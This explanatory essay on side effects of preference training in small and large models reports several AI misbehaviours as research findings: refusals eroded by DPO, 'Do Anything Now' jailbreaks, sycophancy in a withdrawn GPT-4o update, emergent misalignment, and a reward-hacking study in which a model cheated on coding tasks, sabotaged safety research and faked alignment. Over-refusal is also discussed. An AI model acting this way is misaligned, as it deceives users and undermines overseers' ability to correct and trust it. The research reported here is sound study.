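If a student's half-billion-parameter policy never exploits its reward, the student can't tell whether the reward is sound or the policy is too weak to exploit it. Training a larger policy against the same reward would help distinguish the two. Best-of-n sampling from a larger model is less work because it needs no training, and reading the highest-scoring responses may expose a loophole that the small policy never reached.

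## Which side effects can a small model show?

Preference training can have unintended effects on a model even if the reward is sound. Answers can become longer or more alike, skills can get worse, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can start refusing fewer of them. Some of these effects follow from the training formulas and can appear in models of almost any size. Others require a model that already has the behavior that training weakens, such as refusing requests, or a product with real users.

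### Longer answers

DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so when the chosen response is longer, training can lower the loss by raising the log-probability of every token equally. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The chosen response gains 15 and the rejected one gains 5. With β = 0.1, the margin is 1.0 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. With length-normalised DPO, the same change produces a margin of zero.

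Normalising doesn't remove a preference for length in the labels. If a judge usually picks the longer answer, DPO can exaggerate the difference, as it did with headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. Pairs in which a 300-token answer beats a 200-token one could similarly push a model's answers well past 300 tokens. The original GRPO loss can add to the problem because it penalises long wrong answers less than short ones.

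None of this requires a large model, so a student may well see answers get longer in a model with half a billion parameters. But the size of the increase depends heavily on the judge and the preference pairs, and it won't predict the increase under another training recipe.

Length also distorts the measurement of quality. AlpacaEval corrects for answer length when comparing a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Lambert and colleagues report that DPO raised Tülu 3's score on that test from 12.4 to 33.5 at 8 billion parameters and from 30.4 to 49.8 at 405 billion, so longer answers alone probably don't explain the gains. A student who uses an uncorrected win rate could mistake longer answers for better ones.

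### Less varied answers

The objective itself causes some loss of variety. Suppose the reference model gives the panicking presenter a warm answer half the time and a brisk one the other half, and labellers prefer the warm answer in 55% of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a difference of only 0.2 in score, r. The model that maximizes the objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), so the odds of a warm answer become e^(0.2/β) to 1.

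| β | Share of warm answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.02 | More than 99.9% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the labellers' split. At the much lower values that developers normally use, training turns a slight preference into a near-certainty, even with a perfect reward model. The calculation doesn't depend on model size, so a small model can show this effect too. The repeated opening line in one of Raychev and colleagues' story-writing runs may be an example.

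Evidence from Tülu 3 is less direct. Its HumanEval score counts a programming problem as solved if at least one of ten sampled answers works, which rewards variety. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten if the attempts are independent, but it loses this advantage if it writes the same program every time. After DPO, the score fell from 86.2 to 83.9 at 8 billion parameters, barely changed at 70 billion and rose from 95.7 to 97.2 at 405 billion. The drop at 8 billion could reflect less variety or weaker programming, and telling them apart would require single-attempt scores.

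Large commercial models can be repetitive. When Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o to write training prompts, they gave it descriptions of imaginary people, drawn from a collection of about 250,000, to keep the prompts from falling into a few patterns. But their use of these descriptions doesn't show how much of the repetition came from preference training.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

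Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study what they call likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the chosen response less probable. The displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, but they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to answers with the opposite meaning.

They first tested this on a task in which a model says in one word whether it agrees with a statement. After a short SFT stage, they ran DPO on a single prompt, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

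| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
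| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm. Llama's "Yes" almost vanished, but other forms of "yes" replaced it, such as one with a space in front, which a language model treats as a different token. The harmful cases came from pairs of responses with similar meanings.

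A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and each possible next token z has its own list, W_z. The token's score is the dot product h · W_z. For a single-token response, DPO moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, which changes the score of every token, including ones that aren't in the pair.

Suppose the lists have only two entries, for negativity and mildness, with No = (2, 1), Never = (3, 0) and Yes = (−2, 1). The difference between No and Never is (−1, 1), which points towards mild and positive words. A step of size one in that direction changes the score of No by −1, Never by −3 and Yes by +3. If the probabilities started at 85% for No, 10% for Never and 5% for Yes, they become about 24%, 0.4% and 76%. The score gap between No and Never has widened, as the loss requires, but the model now usually outputs Yes.

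For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement. Let H_c be the sum of the model's internal lists at each position in the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

A high CHES score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The researchers tested the score on UltraFeedback by running DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. For all three models, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the outcome.

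Response length also affects the score. The internal vectors of different responses usually point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response tends to make H_c · H_r larger. Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response.

### How training to refuse can reduce refusals

Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can defeat the purpose of safety training. They had two finished assistants, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, each write two responses to every unsafe prompt. A judge model rated refusals above compliance, and when both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. Both assistants already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

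After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and much of the lost probability went to harmful answers. Building the pairs from the models' own responses (on-policy data) did not prevent this.

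The drop was larger for Llama, but the two models come from different families, so comparing them can't establish that larger models are more vulnerable. Training on pairs in which both responses complied with the request also lowered the refusal rate, so the damage didn't come only from pairs of refusals.

When trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but refusals rose less than with filtering. Training on human-labelled responses from a wider range of models caused no displacement either.

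A student can therefore observe displacement at 1 billion parameters, and its effect on refusals at 2 billion if the model can already refuse requests. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general assistants, so much of the displacement in ordinary chat data may be harmless, and these results don't show that DPO usually makes production models less safe. Displacement can still occur with length-normalised DPO, because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the preferred and rejected responses' average log-probabilities per token.

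### Other skills after narrow training

A model can also lose skills that the training data don't cover. CS336 students look for this loss, called the "alignment tax". Li found almost no such loss in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics. Before training, the model averaged 59.30% on three tests of science questions and common sense. After training with one of six methods, it averaged between 59.01% and 59.48%, even though the best method had raised its mathematics score from 31% to 58%. At 7 billion parameters, the methods also differed little on the three tests.

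Li concludes that training on mathematics neither helps nor hurts general abilities, but the tests are too narrow to support that conclusion. They are multiple-choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer, follow a format or decide whether to refuse. Training was also brief, at three passes of 400 small batches, and used a low learning rate. Li's 3-billion-parameter models got worse at writing answers to mathematics problems, a kind of damage that multiple-choice tests could miss.

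A short training run on a narrow task can evidently leave other skills mostly intact in very large models as well as small ones. For the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, Lambert and colleagues restricted the RLVR stage to competition mathematics from the MATH dataset and stopped after 75 steps. The MATH score rose by 7.4 points. None of the scores for knowledge, reasoning, programming, instruction-following, chat or safety changed by more than 1.6 points, and several went up.

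### Trade-offs in a broad recipe

The preference stage of Tülu 3 had larger side effects. Each cell in the table gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 93.1, 87.2, 85.5 | 94.4, 89.0, 88.3 | 87.7, 85.5, 86.7 |
| MATH | 31.5, 42.0, 43.7 | 53.7, 62.3, 63.0 | 63.4, 59.9, 67.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 76.2, 84.3, 87.6 | 91.1, 93.5, 93.5 | 93.6, 94.2, 95.5 |
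| Instruction-following | 72.8, 81.1, 82.4 | 82.1, 82.6, 83.2 | 82.4, 85.0, 86.0 |
| Chat quality | 12.4, 33.5, 34.5 | 26.3, 49.6, 49.8 | 30.4, 49.8, 51.4 |

These comparisons between stages are fair because the developers tested all three stages of each model in the same way. Comparing scores from different tables can be misleading. On the knowledge test MMLU, for example, the 8B SFT model scored 62.1 with five worked examples in the prompt and 65.9 when asked to summarise its reasoning first. The DPO model scored 68.7 with the second method, a gain of 2.8 points, but comparing that score with 62.1 would give a gain of 6.6. The developers also used different numbers of worked examples for the 405B model on MMLU and two other tests, so those scores aren't comparable across model sizes.

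DPO raised MATH scores by about 10 points at 8B and 9 at 70B but lowered them by 3.5 at 405B. The drop is about five times the standard error of a single score, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs might explain it, since the table reports one run. Another possibility is that many answers in the preference data came from models weaker at mathematics than the 405B model. RLVR then raised the 405B score by over 5 points after only 25 steps, more than making up the loss. A student who sees DPO improve a small model's mathematics therefore can't assume that it would help a model that is already good at mathematics.

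The damage also depends on the skill. In a 70B model, DPO raised the score on a test of common misconceptions from 55.7 to 67.9 but lowered reading comprehension from 77.2 to 74.1. A student who measured only one of these skills could conclude that preference training is harmless or that it is harmful, depending on which one they chose.

### What the safety scores measure

The safety score is an average of six tests, most of which measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. A separate model classifies each response as a refusal or not. The 8B model's decline was far from even across the six tests.

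| Safety test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (HarmBench) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Mixed requests (WildGuardTest) | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| Thirteen jailbreak methods (JailbreakTrigger) | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Adversarial requests, some harmless (WildJailbreak) | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Safe and unsafe requests that look alike (XSTest) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |

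A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in instructions to ignore the rules, and the test that uses them accounts for more than half of the overall decline. At 70B, the score on this test fell from 93.7 to 67.7, which accounts for about 70% of the decline. The models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so the weakness is much more specific than it appears from the average.

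The training data could explain the drop in safety. Removing the safety data from SFT lowered the 8B model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other skills roughly unchanged. In the preference stage, GPT-4o rated responses on four qualities, none of which was harmlessness, so a refusal could easily lose to a more helpful answer. RLVR then rewarded the model for correct math and for satisfying constraints, but not for refusing. Likelihood displacement might also have contributed, but these scores can't show whether it did.

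Some of the decline may have been welcome. XSTest includes 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe requests. A model that refused everything would score 100 on HarmBench but 44 on XSTest. The 8B model's XSTest score rose after both DPO and RLVR while its refusals of harmful requests fell, which suggests that it had become less likely to refuse safe ones. Confirming this would require separate XSTest scores for the safe and unsafe requests.

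Over-refusal is hard to study in a typical student pipeline. A base model trained on general chat may rarely refuse anything, and random refusals don't show how an assistant confuses harmless requests with harmful ones. Lambert and colleagues found it useful to include contrasting safe prompts in SFT to prevent over-refusal. A student who starts from a small assistant already trained by a company could see over-refusal, but would be measuring changes to that company's safety training.

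### Flattery from real users

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter people or agree with them when they are wrong. It can arise if labellers reward agreement, and in principle a student could produce it in a small model by choosing agreeable answers throughout a dataset. Production developers face the harder problem of noticing sycophancy they didn't intend.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because the model had become too flattering. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

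This resembles Meta's trouble with version 12 of its character model, which also looked good on one of its main measures. But OpenAI's trial with users didn't reveal the problem, perhaps because people enjoy flattery in the short term. A classroom exercise with a fixed judge can reward agreement, but it can't reproduce the developer's difficulty in working out what feedback means when millions of people press a button for different reasons.

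### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, researchers used SFT to train GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to express a wish to harm people. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure examples from that of fine-tuning in general.

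The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "end the friendship" after training on secure code. After training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion showed a significant effect with both random seeds. Three other models showed it with one seed, and the remaining seven, including the smallest, didn't show it with either.

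Model size correlated with the strength of the effect (0.67), but a few very large models strongly influence that figure. Models that were better aligned at the start also deteriorated more, which fits the idea that a model must first behave well for its behaviour to get worse. The effect appeared late in training, usually after the model had learned most of the coding task. Smaller models might therefore need longer training to show it, and the single pass through 5,400 examples may have been too short.

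*Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, also reported severe misalignment in smaller open models, including after training on dangerous medical advice. They did the work in the final week of a training programme for alignment researchers, so its scale is close to that of a classroom exercise. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study that found uniformly low rates in models from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

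The training data may explain much of this disagreement. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) switched the format of several datasets between ordinary advice and computer code while keeping the content the same. Switching the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5% in their experiments on larger models. Prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data also produced worse answers after training. A small model that stays well behaved after training on insecure code might still misbehave after training on bad medical advice, which looks more like the test questions.

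Apparent recovery can also depend on the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), much of the apparent, almost immediate recovery from misalignment after a few good examples came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Misalignment is also hard to measure in small models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points to evidence that the usual scores depend on the judge and don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A damaged half-billion-parameter model may write something alarming because it can no longer write coherently. Comparing it with a matched model trained on harmless data, and testing for coherence, helps distinguish misalignment from lost ability.

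All of these small-scale experiments used SFT on examples someone had chosen. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can produce the effect without any examples of broad misbehaviour. Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments where they knew it could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and to pretend to share its developers' goals. Later safety training improved its behaviour in ordinary chat but not in many agentic tasks.

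A student can't easily reproduce that result with a small policy. The policy would have to discover or understand the cheat, use it often enough for training to reinforce it, and be capable of sabotage. Training a small model on examples of cheating avoids the first two requirements, but may not produce the same effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which SFT on such examples caused little or no broad misalignment in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

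## How can an exercise come closer to production?

Open recipes come with finished models, preference data and sometimes records of many training runs. Students can use these without paying for the training that produced them. The main expense is renting GPUs. In November 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed the PCIe version of Nvidia's H100 at $2.89 an hour.

### Evaluate a finished recipe

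Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), links to the SFT, DPO and final models for Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with a reward model and the training code. Ai2 has released the same three stages for Olmo 3. Students can run identical tests on each stage and compare their results with the published ones. These are Ai2's scores for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

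| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| Unfamiliar instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |

In one recipe, instruction-following fell after DPO and then rose well above its starting level, while chat quality rose and then lost almost half of the gain. In Tülu 3, both rose at every stage. Students who evaluate both recipes can see that DPO's effects depend on the data and the starting model.

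Students can also learn that a small difference in scores may be chance. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the 3.3-point drop after DPO could be chance. A more sensitive test compares the two checkpoints prompt by prompt and counts the prompts that only one of them gets right. Stanford has CS336 students count the answers that their scoring code can't parse, which is worth copying because a training stage can raise a score just by making the format more consistent.

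Mahadik and colleagues spent 86 H100 hours evaluating their 8-billion-parameter UltraFeedback runs, or roughly one hour per checkpoint for eleven benchmarks and two judges. Evaluating three 8B Tülu 3 checkpoints should therefore cost only about $9. Evaluating the reasoning models would cost far more, since Ai2 recommends allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

Students will see what changed at each stage but not why, and they won't see the models the developers rejected. Geng and Lambert describe one SFT model that scored lower than another but did much better after both went through DPO. A team that kept only the higher-scoring SFT model would have ended up with the worse final model. A class would have to train two SFT models and run DPO on both to see this.

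### Shrink the mixture and remove one part

A random sample of 10,000 pairs from Tülu 3's 8B mixture would contain about 4,287 pairs built on SFT prompts, 2,414 with added constraints, 1,534 from UltraFeedback, 1,032 from WildChat and 733 with one constraint relaxed. Students can train one model on this sample and a second with one component removed. They should replace the removed pairs with extra pairs from the other components so that both models train on the same amount of data.

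About 716 of the pairs built on SFT prompts contain a response from Tülu 3's own 8B SFT model. Those responses were on-policy for Tülu 3 but are off-policy for a student's half-billion-parameter model. To train on the same number of on-policy pairs, students would have to sample new responses from their own SFT model and have a judge label them.

The choice of component matters because many removals would have no visible effect. With 541 test prompts, a student couldn't detect the one-point gain that Tülu 3 got from verified constraint pairs. Removing a component from the SFT data is more likely to show an effect, since Tülu 3's 8B model lost more than 18 points on the relevant test without its persona or safety data. The effects may be smaller in a small model trained on a small sample, but they could shrink considerably and still be detectable.

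Judging by Mahadik and colleagues' runs on 60,000 pairs, two training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 10,000 pairs would take about two H100 hours. The exercise teaches students to connect a skill to its data, but it leaves out the long search that produced the data proportions. Geng and Lambert list prompt mixing among the details that researchers had not studied.

### Compare two model sizes

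A class can pool its runs to test whether the ranking of settings at one model size holds at another. If each of 30 students does one run, the class can test five settings at two sizes, with three random seeds for each combination. The sizes need to be far enough apart. In the Qwen3 experiments, rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters largely agreed, so that pair would give false reassurance, and 0.6 and 4 billion would be a better choice.

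On 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, Mahadik and colleagues' runs averaged 5.8 H100 hours at 0.6 billion parameters and 8 hours at 4 billion. The larger model was nearly seven times the size but used only 40% more GPU time, probably because the smaller one leaves much of an H100 idle. All 30 runs, with an evaluation of each final model, would take about 236 H100 hours and cost about $680.

The class may not see a reversal, though. The clearest one appeared with Olmo 3's preference data, while on UltraFeedback the same learning rate did best at every size. Runs on the Olmo 3 data averaged 23 hours at 0.6 billion parameters and 99 hours at 4 billion, so 30 such runs would cost about $5,300 before evaluation. With only five settings, two random orders would have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time, so students should report the gaps between settings as well as the order. Even a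 clear result at 4 billion parameters would be weak evidence about models with 70 billion.

### Use published runs in place of a sweep

Students can study the reversal on a laptop, without training anything. Mahadik and colleagues released the scores of their Qwen3 and Llama models at every saved checkpoint, with the training cost and all eleven benchmark results. Producing these took 11,849 H100 hours, which would cost about $34,000 at Runpod's price.

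A good assignment would give students the scores from the first 30% of training, ask them to choose a setting, and then reveal the final results. They could calculate the regret of that choice and compare it with the regret from copying another model's best setting or choosing the one with the lowest validation loss.

A more advanced class could test automatic methods of searching for good settings. The researchers fitted models to the logged scores to estimate results for untested settings, then simulated several search methods. One method, conformal quantile regression (CQR), uses finished runs to predict a range of likely results for each new setting. With a budget of roughly sixteen full runs, it beat random search by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations in chat quality under all four fitted models. With about two full runs, no method was detectably better than random search, because there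 were too few results to choose settings well before the budget ran out. Most students can afford only a few runs, so they have little to gain from a sophisticated search.

The release doesn't include the trained models or the cluster's logs. Students can see that a setting scored badly, but without the model they can't read its answers to find out how. Without the logs, they also can't see the crashes. Geng and Lambert say of larger runs that "every random problem that can hit will", and the fix they list for one such problem included communication settings, the way the model was split across GPUs, and details of the forward pass.

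### Make the scoring harder to fool

Students can make the results of almost any exercise more convincing by training with more random seeds. If two methods each vary between seeds as much as DPO did in Li's runs, and a student trains three models with each, the methods' average scores must differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Using three seeds instead of one triples the training compute, and many students will find that their improvement disappears, which is useful to learn in a course.

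Adding a second judge is cheaper because it needs no extra training. Renting two GPUs from Runpod, enough to run Stanford's 70-billion-parameter judge, costs $5.38 an hour in total, so a class should share one judge server. When two judges disagree, Mahadik and colleagues recommend having people check before making an important decision. Students can do this checking. If 30 students each compare 20 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, their 600 judgements are enough to estimate a win rate to within about 4 percentage points.

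The test should also include tasks that are similar but not identical to the trained ones. An instructor could divide the types of writing constraint into two groups, train on one and test on both. Between DPO and the final model, Olmo 3's reasoning model gained 8.4 points on IFEval and 13.2 on IFBench, while Tülu 3's 8B model gained about one point or less on IFEval and on its own set of new constraints. Students would have to check which constraints Olmo 3's training data contained before concluding that it generalised better.

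These checks still leave out real users, and two judges can share a bias. Students who rate answers for a grade are also a poor sample of the people who use a commercial assistant.

### A budget for 30 students

A class could fully fine-tune a model with about half a billion parameters or use LoRA on one with 7 or 8 billion. With the usual optimizer, full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A 0.6-billion-parameter model therefore needs roughly 10 gigabytes, but an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128, too much for one H100. LoRA freezes the 8B model's weights, which take about 16 gigabytes and also serve as the reference model when the added matrices are switched off.

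Suppose each student starts from an SFT model that the instructor supplies, runs DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with three seeds, and evaluates the starting model and the three trained models. The table uses Mahadik and colleagues' average times and adds 50% to the training time to allow for failed runs. They didn't use LoRA, so the 8B column estimates LoRA training time as two-thirds of their full fine-tuning time. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) attributes that ratio to tests by Hugging Face.

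| H100 hours per student | Full fine-tuning, 0.6B | LoRA, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three training runs | 17.3 | 37.6 |
| Four evaluations | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Failed runs | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| Total | 28.9 | 60.2 |
| Cost per student | $84 | $174 |
| Cost for 30 students | $2,500 | $5,200 |

The LoRA estimate is much less certain. If LoRA saved no more time here than it did for Feng and Yang on GPT-2, the class would pay about $7,700. But better software could lower the cost. Huynh assumes that one A100, an older and cheaper GPU, can process 14 million tokens an hour when training an 8B model with LoRA. At that speed, one DPO run would cost about $12 if a prompt and response together average 500 tokens, compared with $36 in the table. However, Huynh's employer rents out GPUs and has an interest in making them look cheap. Optimised software could also speed up the small model.

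Prices also vary. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, which would raise the two totals to about $3,100 and $6,400. Availability may be a bigger risk for a course with fixed deadlines. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out in early 2026, so an instructor should reserve them before term starts.

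### Hosted training

A hosted service runs the GPUs and charges for the tokens that students process. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists LoRA training of Qwen3-8B on its Tinker service at $0.44 per million tokens. With the same 500-token assumption, one DPO run costs about $26, plus up to $26 for the reference model's log-probabilities. Students can calculate these once and reuse them, so three runs and the allowance for failures would cost about $145 per student, excluding evaluation.

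Tinker costs more than a fully used rented GPU, but students rarely keep a GPU busy. At Runpod's price of $2.09 an hour for an A100 and Huynh's processing speed, training on a fully used GPU costs about $0.15 per million tokens. Tinker is cheaper if the rented GPU would sit idle more than about two-thirds of the time, which is plausible while a student is debugging.

Grants can cover the full cost. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announced $250 in credits per student for classes and said that a Stanford course was using the service to compare ways of personalising language models. Duke University's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* describes students in a language-processing course using the same service for post-training in their final projects. Both are announcements rather than evaluations, and neither reports an instructor's view of what students learned.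 Weights & Biases' *W&B Training Pricing* lists another service as free during a public preview, but a course can't rely on the preview lasting all term.

Hosted models can also disappear between one year's course and the next. Thinking Machines retired Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and the base version of Qwen3-8B in June 2026, and the smallest model on its November list had 4 billion parameters. An exercise built around a 1-billion-parameter model, such as the CSE 5525 project, would need a different model. The remaining version of Qwen3-8B is a finished assistant, so using it brings the drawbacks of starting from one. The closest base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, costs over three times as much to train.

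### The case for staying small

The best argument for a small model is that students can understand the whole program. At 0.6 billion parameters, the model, its reference copy and the optimizer fit on one GPU, and the training loop can be a page or two of ordinary code. Mahadik and colleagues had to split an 8-billion-parameter model across several GPUs for full fine-tuning. A hosted service handles that work, but students can't step through the code it runs.

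Small runs also make errors easier to trace. A student can train on one preference pair before training on thousands. The DPO loss should start at 0.69 and fall close to zero. If it starts anywhere else, the model and its reference probably differ when they should be identical. The student can print the log-probability of every token, change one line and try again. An instructor can also plant a bug, such as excluding the end-of-sequence token from the SFT loss, and have students find it from the model's failure to stop answering. In a large distributed run, a beginner would struggle to tell such a mistake from a fault in the cluster.

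Using a smaller model saves only a modest amount of time on a fast GPU. By the same estimates, a trial on 2,000 pairs would take about 12 minutes with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 25 minutes with an 8-billion-parameter model using LoRA. A cheaper GPU may suit the small model better. Runpod's RTX 4090, at $0.89 an hour, would cost less than an H100 if the run took less than about three times as long.

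A small exercise also leaves money to evaluate larger models. CS224R's $100 of credit would cover the $84 plan and an evaluation of all three Tülu 3 checkpoints at 8 billion parameters.
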